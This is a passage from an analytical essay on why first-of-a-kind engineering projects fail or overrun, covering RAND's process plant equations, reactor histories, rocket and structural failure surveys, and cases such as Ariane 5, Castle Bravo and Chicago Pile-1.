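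Output had no clear relation to a plant's size or cost, and plants completed later in the period ran no better than earlier ones. The team also found no link between building a pilot plant and better results, though many companies had supplied too little information to settle the question. The team still advised anyone building a demonstration plant to use full-size equipment, because both of the study's equations counted a process as new if it had worked only on a smaller scale.

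### The equation for cost

Merrow and colleagues then compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the plants' final costs. Estimates made during research averaged 49% of the final cost, although estimators expected them to be within about 40% either way. The preliminary estimates that managers used to decide whether to pay for a full design averaged 78%. Estimates made when the design was nearly complete averaged 93%.

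Companies often blamed inflation, new regulations, strikes or bad weather. Such outside causes, together with deliberate changes to a plant's size or products, accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate. The team removed them before fitting this equation:

*R* = 1.122 − 0.00297*T* − 0.0213*I* − 0.0114*C* + 0.00111*E* − *kD*

*R* is the estimate divided by the final cost, so a value of 0.5 means the plant cost twice the estimate. *T* is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on technology new to commercial use. *I* rates, from 0 to 5, trouble with impurities building up in the process, and *C* is the number of process steps. *E* is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate included: land, initial supplies and staff wages before opening.

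*D* measures how vaguely the company had defined the project. It runs from 2, for a finished design on a well-studied site, to 8, for a project with no site and no engineering work. Its weight *k* is 0.0401 if the company has shown that the process works on a large scale, and 0.0636 if the process is still in research and development. Vague plans therefore do more harm when the technology is immature.

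Suppose the same coal plant's process is still in development, new technology makes up 40% of the estimated cost, impurities rate a 3, the plant has six steps, the estimate includes one of the three extra items, and *D* is 6. The equation gives 0.53, so the plant would cost about 1.9 times the estimate. If the company first proves the process on a large scale and defines the project well enough to bring *D* down to 3, a new estimate would have a ratio of 0.79, and the plant would cost about 1.3 times that estimate.

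The cost equation explains 83% of the variation, with a typical error of about eight percentage points. Most plants contributed two or more of the 106 estimates, so the sample is less informative than 106 independent estimates would be. The team also left out estimates that had been lowered on managers' orders. These were usually even further from the final cost than the ones they replaced, so a better understanding of the technology would not have corrected them.

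### Later evidence on process plants

The 15 plants that processed solids did much worse than the others, so RAND studied them further. *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (Merrow, 1986) found that their main problems were physical and mechanical rather than chemical. Materials jammed or behaved unpredictably, equipment wore away, and waste was hard to handle. New solids plants did no better than old ones, so the industry had apparently not learned to prevent these problems.

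Hess (1985) concluded in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that companies typically need four or five years to fix basic performance problems in innovative plants. This fits the earlier study's conclusion that a plant still running badly after a year rarely improves much unless its owner pays for major changes.

Merrow later founded Independent Project Analysis, a firm that advises companies on large projects. His *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (2024) draws on the firm's records of almost 1,300 projects with some new technology. These results deserve more caution than RAND's because the firm sells help with the problems he describes and outsiders can't check its data, but the sample is about 30 times as large.

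The newer figures again link new technology to higher costs and lower output. Each new step adds an average of 3.1% to cost overruns, measured from the estimate on which the company approved the project. Companies raise their reserve for unexpected costs by only 0.3% per step. Merrow attributes this small increase to the politics of getting projects approved, not to estimators misunderstanding the risk.

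The two studies disagree on whether connecting proven steps in a new combination has a separate effect on output. In 1981 the team found none. In the larger sample, each new combination lowered output in months 7 to 12 by 4.7% of the designed level and added half a month to start-up. The earlier result may reflect the small sample, because an effect of that size would be hard to detect in 43 plants that varied so widely.

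A technology that other companies already use, but that is new to the company building the plant, is also associated with 8% more cost growth. This resembles the gap between new and experienced rocket developers but is much smaller. Merrow argues that after innovation slowed around 2000, companies lost many of the people who knew how to develop new processes, and that recent clean-energy projects are repeating mistakes from 30 years ago.

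More surprisingly, he found no link between new technology and late completion. He attributes this to companies prioritizing innovative projects by giving them more resources and often paying extra for speed. New reactor designs, by contrast, are notorious for being late.

### Reactors that had accidents

RAND fitted its equations to process plants, and they may not apply to power stations. Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987), in *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, tested them on a proposed station that would generate electricity by passing hot, electrically charged gas through a magnetic field. The results seemed reasonable, but the team wanted data from four to six power plant projects so that the method would apply better to such plants. For reactors, most of the evidence comes from individual histories.

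Starting a chain reaction has usually been easier than building a reactor that can run safely for years. The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, achieved a chain reaction in 1942. Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I), in Idaho, powered four light bulbs in December 1951, in one of the first demonstrations of nuclear electricity, but in November 1955 its operators accidentally melted nearly half the core.

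The team was testing the reactor because it became unstable when little coolant flowed through it. As the fuel rods heated up, they bowed inwards, which brought the fuel closer together and increased the power further. When the power began to rise quickly, an operator used the slow-moving control rods instead of the fast shutdown. Engineers later built a core that held the rods firmly in place, and the instability disappeared, which was good evidence that the bowing had caused it.

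SL-1, a small army reactor at the same Idaho site, first ran in 1958. On 3 January 1961 three men were reconnecting its control rods after a shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod about 10 centimetres by hand, but one of them lifted it about 50. Within milliseconds the power rose to thousands of times its normal maximum, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three. Nobody knows why he raised the rod so far, but the design made the accident possible, because raising that one rod was enough to start a runaway reaction.

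Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, started in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The piece came from plates that designers had added late in the project to protect the bottom of the vessel if fuel ever melted. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

All three reactors had run for at least two years before their accidents, so a count of first start-ups would classify all three as successes. Their flaws were latent, like the weak joints in the Shuttle's boosters. The accidents also don't give a failure rate, because engineers built 52 reactors at the Idaho site, many of them the first of their kind, and most never had a serious accident.

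### Reactors that ran poorly

Fort St. Vrain, a 330-megawatt helium-cooled reactor in Colorado, first sustained a chain reaction in 1974 but did not enter commercial service until 1979. It closed in 1989 after producing only about 15% of what it could have generated at full power. Its unusual fuel worked well, but the machines that circulated the helium, whose bearings used water as a lubricant, were the main trouble. Water leaked into the reactor, corroded parts and caused long shutdowns.

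Monju, a Japanese reactor cooled by liquid sodium, first supplied electricity in August 1995. In December the flow of sodium made the casing of a temperature sensor vibrate until it broke, and the leaking sodium caught fire. As at Tacoma Narrows, the designers had done careful calculations but left out the motion that caused the failure. They had checked the casing for vibration across the flow but not along it. The operator then concealed video of the damage, which made the public and local officials far less willing to let the reactor restart.

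Monju restarted in 2010, but within months a three-tonne machine for moving fuel fell into the reactor vessel. In 2016 the government decided to close the plant. It had operated for about 250 days and cost at least a trillion yen, or roughly $9 billion.

Superphénix in France was also sodium-cooled but much larger, at 1,200 megawatts. It joined the grid in January 1986 and last ran in December 1996. Over its life it generated less than a tenth of the electricity it could have generated at full power. A tank used for moving fuel leaked sodium in 1987, air contaminated the coolant in 1990, and snow brought down part of the turbine hall roof later that year.

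Engineering problems explain only part of this record. By one common count, the reactor spent 53 months operating, 25 months under technical repair and 66 months waiting for political and administrative decisions. It was running fairly well by 1996, but the government closed it permanently the following year, after an election, so nobody found out whether its engineers had fixed the main problems.

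In all three reactors the nuclear physics worked broadly as intended, and much of the trouble came from pumps, sensors, tanks and handling equipment. Engineers understood these parts reasonably well in other settings but had much less experience of running them for years in hot sodium or helium. The pattern was similar in solids plants, where mechanical problems outweighed chemical ones.

### Reactors that worked but came late

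The best-known recent projects are different because their reactors do generate electricity. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France use the EPR, a large French-German design. Vogtle 3 in the US state of Georgia uses the AP1000, which the American company Westinghouse designed to need fewer pumps and valves.

| Project | Construction began | Planned start | Actual start | Early cost estimate | Later cost figure |
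|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 | August 2005 | 2009 | April 2023 | €3 billion | About €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3 | December 2007 | 2012 | December 2024 (first power) | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion |
| Vogtle 3 (costs include Vogtle 4) | March 2013 | 2016 | July 2023 | About $14 billion | About $35 billion |

The cost figures treat inflation and interest differently, so they are only roughly comparable. Flamanville's €13.2 billion, for example, is in 2015 prices and leaves out financing costs. France's national auditors put the full cost at about €23.7 billion in 2023 prices.

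Even so, the early estimates came to only 25% to 40% of the later figures. In RAND's sample, estimates made once engineering was at least 30% complete averaged 83% of the final cost, after adjustments for inflation and other outside causes. The reactor builders' estimates at the start of construction were much less reliable than the average process company's at a similar stage. The builders had also started construction before finishing the detailed designs, and the cost equation predicts larger overruns for projects with this kind of poor definition.

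#### First and later units of the same design

If the delays came mainly from a design's novelty, later units of that design should take less time to build. The next table gives the time from first concrete to first electricity.

| Design | Unit | First concrete | First electricity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | Olkiluoto 3, Finland | August 2005 | March 2022 | 16.6 |
| EPR | Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | December 2024 | 17.0 |
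| EPR | Taishan 1, China | November 2009 | June 2018 | 8.6 |
| EPR | Taishan 2, China | April 2010 | June 2019 | 9.2 |
| AP1000 | Sanmen 1, China | April 2009 | June 2018 | 9.2 |
| AP1000 | Sanmen 2, China | December 2009 | August 2018 | 8.7 |
| AP1000 | Vogtle 3, US | March 2013 | April 2023 | 10.1 |
| AP1000 | Vogtle 4, US | November 2013 | March 2024 | 10.3 |
| Hualong One | Fuqing 5, China | May 2015 | November 2020 | 5.6 |
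| Hualong One | Fuqing 6, China | December 2015 | January 2022 | 6.0 |
| Hualong One | Zhangzhou 1, China | October 2019 | November 2024 | 5.1 |
| Hualong One | Zhangzhou 2, China | September 2020 | November 2025 | 5.2 |

The second unit at each site was hardly faster to build than the first, and often slower. But builders had started it within about a year of starting the first, long before anyone could learn from a finished unit. Merrow and colleagues had warned in 1981 that they expected a second plant to run better only if its designers waited to see how the first one ran and then avoided new changes.

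The Vogtle team did learn something during testing. The main test at operating temperature and pressure before fuel loading took about three months at Vogtle 3 and about six weeks at Vogtle 4. The time from first electricity to commercial service also fell, from four months to two. These gains were small compared with a construction time of ten years.

The first Hualong One unit was built close to schedule, although the complete design was new. The design drew heavily on reactors that Chinese companies had already built many times, and the same workers and suppliers were still active. This fits the earlier pattern for rockets, where experienced teams and proven parts were associated with fewer failures.

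#### First units of 2025 and 2026

Russia connected the first VVER-TOI, an updated version of its standard large reactor, to the grid at Kursk at the end of 2025. Construction had begun about 7.7 years earlier, in April 2018, and was originally due to finish in the early 2020s. That is a moderate delay for a design closely related to many reactors already in service.

India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor was much less familiar to its builders. They began work in 2004 and planned to finish in 2010, but the reactor did not sustain its first chain reaction until April 2026. The approved cost more than doubled. Like Monju and Superphénix, it is cooled by sodium, so its first chain reaction is weak evidence of how often it will be able to run.

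A first chain reaction can also be a much smaller achievement than it sounds. In November 2025 the American start-up Valar Atomics achieved one at almost no power, using a test core at a government facility. The test could check calculations of the core's physics but couldn't show whether a complete power plant would work.

Canada began building the first BWRX-300, a small 300-megawatt reactor, at Darlington in 2025 and is due to finish it around 2030. Ontario's government approved C$20.9 billion for four units, including C$7.7 billion for the first unit and the systems all four will share. That leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the others. The plan therefore assumes that the builders will learn quickly, which the builders of the pairs of large reactors described above did not do.

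### Was the design to blame?

Many engineers and nuclear companies argue that regulation, finance and lost supply chains caused most of the delay in Europe and the United States, and that design errors caused less of it. The EPR is good evidence for this view, because builders in China finished the same basic design in about half the time it took in Finland and France. Neither European country had started a reactor for well over a decade before these projects, while China had trained crews and factories that already made reactor parts.

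The problems at the European and American sites often came from manufacturing and construction rather than from how the reactor was supposed to work. Contractors at Flamanville made faulty welds in the main steam pipes, and EDF, the owner, spent years repairing them. A factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections to Vogtle late or with defects, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Interest made each delay more expensive.

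Evidence from older American nuclear plants supports the same view. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported that later American plants of a given type had cost more than the first ones. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings.

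But the designs did cause some of the trouble. China's first EPR (Taishan 1) and first AP1000 (Sanmen 1) were both more than four years late, even with experienced builders. Tests exposed faults in the AP1000's main coolant pumps, and Sanmen 1 was delayed while the manufacturer redesigned them. At Olkiluoto 3, an important pipe vibrated too much during testing and needed dampers. Taishan 1 had run for more than two years when its owner shut it down for about a year because of damaged fuel rods.

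The EPR was about four or five years late at Taishan in China, about twelve at Flamanville in France and about fourteen at Olkiluoto in Finland. If the Chinese delay reflects the problems of a new design, more than half of the European delay came from something else. This comparison is probably too simple, because the European projects started earlier, and some of their extra delay came from finding problems that the builders at Taishan could then learn from.

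Regulatory delays are also hard to separate from design errors. In 2009, American regulators objected to the building meant to protect the AP1000 reactor from outside impacts, because Westinghouse had not shown that it was strong enough. The redesign took time and affected construction, so it could be counted as either a regulatory delay or a design error. The same is true of welds that work but don't meet the standard the owner promised.

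The objection is therefore mostly right about Olkiluoto, Flamanville and Vogtle, where an excellent design would still have needed trained welders, reliable suppliers and a finished set of drawings. It explains much less about Monju or Fort St. Vrain, where parts failed in conditions that the designers had not tested well enough. RAND found that outside causes made up only a quarter of cost underestimates, but that finding may not apply to reactors because it comes from chemical plants that usually took two years or less to build.

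### What comparing projects adds

Of 43 process plants, 22 failed to reach 85% of their designed output. Among the 15 plants that processed solids, 13 fell short of that level, compared with 9 of the 28 that processed liquids or gases. Applying the overall rate of about one in two to every new plant would therefore probably understate the risk for one that processes ore or coal.

Without the performance equation, the best guess for the performance of a plant in the sample is the average of 72%, which is typically off by about 30 points. The equation uses four facts about the plant to reduce that error to about nine points, and engineers can gather all four before construction begins. Even if the error doubled for plants outside the sample, the equation would still be much more useful than the average.

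Comparison also helps to separate possible causes. Because the same reactor design, the EPR, was built in both China and Europe, we can begin to tell a bad design from an unprepared builder, which we couldn't do from a list of late reactors. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because companies don't assign new technology to plants at random. A firm willing to try four new steps at once may also be more hurried or overconfident than one that tries none, and some of the effect of its haste would then appear in the equation as an effect of the new steps.

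There are too few reactors to fit a similar equation. The second table has only three designs, and they differ in technology, country, workforce and date. Several equations could therefore fit the record perfectly and still give quite different predictions for the next reactor.

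## Causes of first-attempt failures and the estimates that missed them

Accident investigators work backwards from a single failure, so they can find causes that a comparison of many projects would miss. Their findings are hard to combine because each inquiry uses its own terms and stops at a different point. In 2018, Williams, Ross and Nieberding tried to combine such findings for space systems in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*. Ross and Nieberding, two former NASA executives, had reviewed 54 failures and serious incidents, of which 26 involved launch vehicles, 16 spacecraft, and 12 other systems such as aircraft and test facilities.

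For each failure, the researchers worked out what people could have done to prevent it. They treated the missing action as a root cause and sorted the root causes into twelve groups.

| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Too little testing of the whole system | 15.7% |
| Engineering errors in design, fabrication or analysis | 13.4% |
| Weak systems engineering (requirements, margins, reviews) | 12.0% |
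| Too little testing of parts and subsystems | 11.9% |
| Process errors, such as skipped or improvised steps | 9.9% |
| Hardware failures | 8.8% |
| Too little time or money ("faster, better, cheaper") | 7.3% |
| Poor programme management | 6.2% |
| Software failures | 4.0% |
| Poor communication between teams | 2.5% |
| Missing or ignored independent reviews | 1.6% |
| Other | 6.7% |

Testing, engineering, systems engineering and process errors make up 63% of the root causes in the table. Williams and colleagues attribute 87% of root causes to human factors, which include every category in the table except hardware and software. Most failures had several root causes, and a random part failure was the sole cause in only one case.

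The 87% human share depends heavily on how the study defines a root cause. If a root cause is something that people should have done and didn't, nearly every failure will have a human cause. When an old part breaks in a new rocket, for example, the study counts the missing test as the cause, not the part. The study also leaves software faults out of the human share, which is odd because a software fault is always somebody's mistake. Including them would raise the share to 91%.

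The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Ross and Nieberding judged the causes themselves, already knowing how each case had ended. They did not examine successful missions in the same way, so the table can't show how often a team skips a test and succeeds anyway. The cases also mix first flights with later ones. The statistical part of the study uses 21 launch vehicle cases, of which only eight came from development flights. The others include Apollo 13 and both Shuttle losses. Williams and colleagues thought the causes were much the same in both groups, but the percentages describe spaceflight failures in general, not just those at the first attempt.

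### Surveys of structural failures

Engineers have made similar surveys of buildings. Matousek and Schneider examined 800 cases of damage (*Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, 1976). They traced 37% of the cases to planning and design, 35% to construction and 5% to use or maintenance, according to *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007). The rest had other causes or several at once.

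For 723 cases, Matousek and Schneider also recorded how people had dealt with whatever triggered the damage, such as a load or a ground condition. People had not considered it in 26% of cases, had considered it incorrectly in another 26%, and had considered it insufficiently in 16%. In 22%, they had known about the danger and accepted the risk. Better analysis might have prevented many of the failures in the first three groups, which make up 68% of cases, but it would not necessarily have changed the decision to accept a known risk.

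Another survey, by Walker, found that larger safety factors could have prevented only about 10% of failures. In 36% of cases, people had misjudged the loads or how the structure would behave, as the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did. Frühwald and colleagues attribute the remaining 90% of Walker's cases to gross human error, but that category is too broad because it includes sabotage and natural catastrophes.

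The share of failures that researchers trace to design also depends on where they find their cases. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) compared three Dutch collections. The main cause lay in the design phase in 15% of cases from a construction newspaper, 26% from arbitration and 61% from voluntary reports. Building inspectors and structural engineers sent in most of the voluntary reports. They often found the mistake before it caused damage, and newspapers rarely cover errors that are corrected on a drawing.

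Like the NASA study, these surveys found that random failures of sound parts are a minor cause. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. But they argue that the label "human error" explains little, because investigators often stop there without asking why the error made sense to the person who made it. A missed calculation may come from ignorance, a rushed schedule or a budget that left no money for checking, and each needs a different remedy.

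Ren and colleagues also quote the Bragg Report, a 1970s British inquiry into falsework, the temporary supports that hold up a structure during construction. The inquiry found that hardly any failure was due to "a problem beyond the scope of current technology". Falsework is mostly familiar technology, so the finding may not hold for designs that go well beyond earlier ones.

### What would have prevented the failure

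Sorting failures by what would have prevented them is a better guide to how much improved design could help than sorting them by who was at fault.

| What was missing | What would have prevented the failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Use of knowledge the team already had | Checking the design against that knowledge | Ariane 5's first flight, Mars Climate Orbiter |
| Knowledge that a calculation or test could have supplied | Doing the calculation or test | A Titan rocket lost in 1999, the Quebec Bridge, ispace's first lander |
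| A fact that nobody had | New research, or a first trial that limits the harm | The Castle Bravo nuclear test |
| Sound manufacture or organisation | Better parts, workmanship or management | The Soviet Mars probes of 1973, the welds at Flamanville, Starliner |

Many failures fit more than one row. Mars Observer is hard to place because a long test of its valves might have exposed the suspected leak, but nobody had a reason to run one. Failures of manufacture and organisation belong in their own row because knowledge alone doesn't prevent them. In 1973, for example, the Soviet engineers launched their probes knowing that the transistors were bad.

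The NASA study has no group for facts that nobody had, so its percentages can't show how common such failures are.

### Ariane 5 and the old software

Europe's Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software from the Ariane 4.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, one active and one backup, to measure its attitude and motion. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On the Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could restart quickly if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change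 software that worked.

The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On the Ariane 4, the number always stayed below this limit. But the Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after liftoff.

The error shut down the backup unit and, about a twentieth of a second later, the active one. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air broke it apart.

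Engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected the code for four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. For horizontal velocity, that reasoning held for the Ariane 4 but not the Ariane 5. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The board found no sign that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against that trajectory, although the team knew both the trajectory and the software's limit.

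A ground test would also have caught the fault. Engineers could have put a real unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerations for an Ariane 5 flight. They originally planned to include real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they believed the units had already passed their own tests. The board accepted their reasons as technically valid but thought the engineers had taken a definite risk. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory.

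In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) argued that the failure came from faulty system engineering rather than a software error, because nobody had properly worked out what the new rocket would require of its computers. Both descriptions fit the facts, since the software did what its specification required.

### A Titan rocket and a test with the wrong numbers

On 30 April 1999, a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage launched Milstar, an American military communications satellite. This type of rocket had flown before, but engineers had loaded a new set of numbers into the flight software. One of these numbers, part of a filter for the measured roll rate, should have been −1.992476, but an engineer entered −0.1992476.

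The wrong number made the filter reduce the measured roll almost to zero. The Centaur could not control its roll, began to tumble, and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

The testers ran the software with default values instead of the ones for this flight. Repeating the test with the real values would probably have exposed the error with little effort. People also checked the numbers by eye, but according to Williams and colleagues, they didn't understand the software well enough to spot the mistake. Staff at the launch site noticed something unusual beforehand but didn't follow it up properly.

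Engineers had decided years earlier that Milstar launches did not need the filter, but they left it in for consistency, much as the Ariane team had kept the alignment code.

The Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, is a similar case in which the whole system was new. Its main mirror had slightly the wrong shape because technicians had placed a lens about 1.3 millimetres out of position in the optical device used to measure the mirror. A test of the complete telescope would have revealed the blurring, but NASA skipped it to save money. Two simpler instruments had detected the error on the ground, but the mirror's makers dismissed those results because they trusted the faulty device, which was supposed to be more precise.

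### Castle Bravo and lithium-7

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. The bomb exploded as intended, but the designers' prediction was wrong and people nearby were not adequately protected.

The bomb's fusion fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces helium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium:

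⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

The designers expected the lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases very fast neutrons, and these can split lithium-7 as well:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction makes tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause another reaction. More than half of the lithium was therefore fuel that the designers had treated as inert. The extra fusion released more neutrons, which caused more fission in the uranium around the fuel.

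The calculation left out the important reaction, so more precise arithmetic would not have helped. Earlier experience didn't help either, because the first full-scale hydrogen device, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium and no lithium.

Fallout from Castle Bravo reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and one died that September. The mistaken physics was only partly responsible for this harm, because the commanders went ahead with the test even though wind forecasts had become less favourable the night before.

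Castle Bravo is one of the clearest examples of a failure caused by a fact nobody knew, but physicists could have discovered that fact without exploding a bomb. They already had equipment that could fire fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory. As with Mars Observer's valves, the difficulty was knowing which of many reasonable assumptions to doubt.

### Chicago Pile-1, a first success

Chicago Pile-1 was at least as new as Castle Bravo, yet it behaved as its designers predicted. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in 1942 under the stands of a university sports ground, using 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide.

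The most important quantity in a reactor is *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. Above 1, the reaction grows. Fermi's team could measure how close *k* was to 1 without reaching it. For each neutron that enters a pile from an outside source, the pile produces a total of about

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons. A pile with *k* = 0.9 multiplies the source by 10, and one with *k* = 0.99 multiplies it by 100. The team counted neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and plotted the inverse of the count. This fell towards zero as *k* approached 1, so they could estimate in advance which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They had also taken measurements on about 30 smaller piles.

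On 2 December the team pulled out a control rod in steps, and at each step Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off. He then announced that after the next step, of 12 inches, the count would keep climbing. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, the reaction doubled about every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. That is 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

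Fermi had also planned for the slow growth. A neutron in such a pile takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. Fermi ran the pile at *k* = 1.0006, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself a thousand times is 1.8, so the reaction could in principle have nearly doubled every second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from fission appear seconds or a minute late. The reaction can't grow without these late neutrons as long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than their share, and Fermi stayed well within this margin, so the reaction grew slowly.

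If Anyone Builds It credits the success of Fermi's pile to understanding, since the project lacked many precautions now expected. The website argues from this that AI developers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood his. It also concedes that Fermi could have been wrong, and that running the pile at very low power avoided many complications of useful reactors. An unknown reaction could have upset his predictions, as one did at Castle Bravo.

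The success came from approaching full power in small steps as well as from theory. If Fermi's theory had been moderately wrong, the neutron counts would probably have differed from his predictions while *k* was still below 1, when stopping was easy. The designers of Castle Bravo had no comparable way to approach full power gradually. A rocket launch is closer to Castle Bravo, because engineers can't stop halfway through the climb to check their figures.

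### Why risk assessments miss early failures

Probabilistic risk assessments work best for parts that fail at a known rate, such as valves that engineers can test by the thousand. The faults in Ariane 5 and the 1999 Titan didn't involve a broken valve or circuit, and the Ariane 5 would have failed every time it flew that trajectory with that software. The uncertainty was over whether such a fault existed, which engineers can't determine from the failure rates of parts.

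Design faults can also make a backup useless. Suppose each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.001², or one in a million. To allow for shared causes, analysts often assume that some fraction β of one unit's failures will affect the other too. The chance of losing both is then approximately

β × 0.001 + ((1 − β) × 0.001)²

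If β is 10%, this comes to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the first estimate. On the Ariane 5, both units ran identical software and measured the same motion, so for this fault β was 100% and the backup gave no protection. The Inquiry Board found that the programme's engineers had concentrated on random hardware failures, for which a backup works well.

Cross and Vesely point out that the assessments also tend to describe a mature rocket, after engineers have removed many such faults.

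Analysts can try to include human error in their estimates, but it takes a lot of work. NASA examined 14 of about 50 available methods and chose four as the most suitable. Williams and colleagues considered all four too cumbersome to use on a whole rocket. A more comprehensive method took 30 pages to analyse only the software failure on the 1999 Titan.

Williams and colleagues proposed a simpler method and tried it on the Centaur stage that later flew on the Titan IV. They scored its 1980s development between 0 and 1 on each of their twelve causes, for a total of 4.20. Of the 359 past launches in their data, 16 were failures with totals of 4.20 or less, so they estimated a failure rate of 16/359, or 4.5%. The stage actually failed once in 15 flights, or 6.7%.

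They call this reasonable agreement, but it is weak evidence for the method. With only 21 failures in the data, the method can't give any rocket an estimate above 21/359, or 5.8%. One failure in 15 is also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 27%, calculated as in the FAA's draft guidance.

The scores for individual causes were much further off. Software and engineering errors both scored zero in the assessment but contributed heavily to the 1999 failure. Systems engineering scored 0.7 in the assessment and zero after the failure. Williams and colleagues suggest this was because other organisations had taken over the stage in the meantime. The overall number was roughly right, but a manager who used the assessment to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong causes.

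### The Space Shuttle's changing odds

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

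Estimates for the main engines differed in the same way. Managers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Such differences suggest the low numbers didn't come from data. Solid rockets like the Shuttle's boosters had a long record, and about 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman thought that, with great care, engineers might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

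Feynman also criticised how NASA had interpreted damage to the rubber seals in the booster joints. Hot gas had burned up to a third of the way through a seal on earlier flights, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge was designed not to crack, so it has no safety factor, even though it's still standing.

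In a 2011 NASA study, Hamlin and colleagues used the whole Shuttle record to apply the agency's latest risk model to earlier versions of the vehicle. They put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 10 per flight early in the programme and 1 in 90 by the end. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because engineers had not yet dealt with the most serious hazards. It fell mainly in steps after the losses of Challenger and Columbia. Williams and colleagues use these results to show that assessments from the early 1990s, after the Challenger accident, were still several times too optimistic.

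The retrospective figures are also estimates, made by analysts who already knew which faults had mattered. The flight record is only a rough test of them. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each of the first 25 flights, the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle was about 27%, so the single loss is compatible with that estimate. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right, the chance of any loss in those flights was about 1 in 4,000. The record is strong evidence against the managers' figure, but it is little help in choosing between 1 in 10 and the engineers' 1 in 100.

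### Failures without negligence

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that some failures would happen even if everybody did their job well. In a 2011 article he called these "epistemic accidents", which happen when an engineering assumption turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to believe it.

Downer's argument starts from the fact that no test is identical to real use. To test how well a jet engine withstands bird strikes, for example, engineers have to choose how heavy the birds should be, how many to use and how fast to fire them. They assume that any remaining differences from a real flight don't matter. They can test that assumption too, but the new test will rest on further assumptions. Models have the same problem, since engineers need tests to check them. At some point engineers have to stop testing and use their judgement. A complex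 system depends on a great many of these judgements, so some will probably be wrong, and following the accepted methods more carefully won't necessarily reveal which.

Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 a large section of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant, but the pilots landed safely. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a crack would open a small flap and release the pressure gently. The engineers had not expected many tiny cracks to form along one row of rivets and join up, which let a much larger piece tear away. He argues that their confidence in the design was reasonable given the theory and tests of the time.

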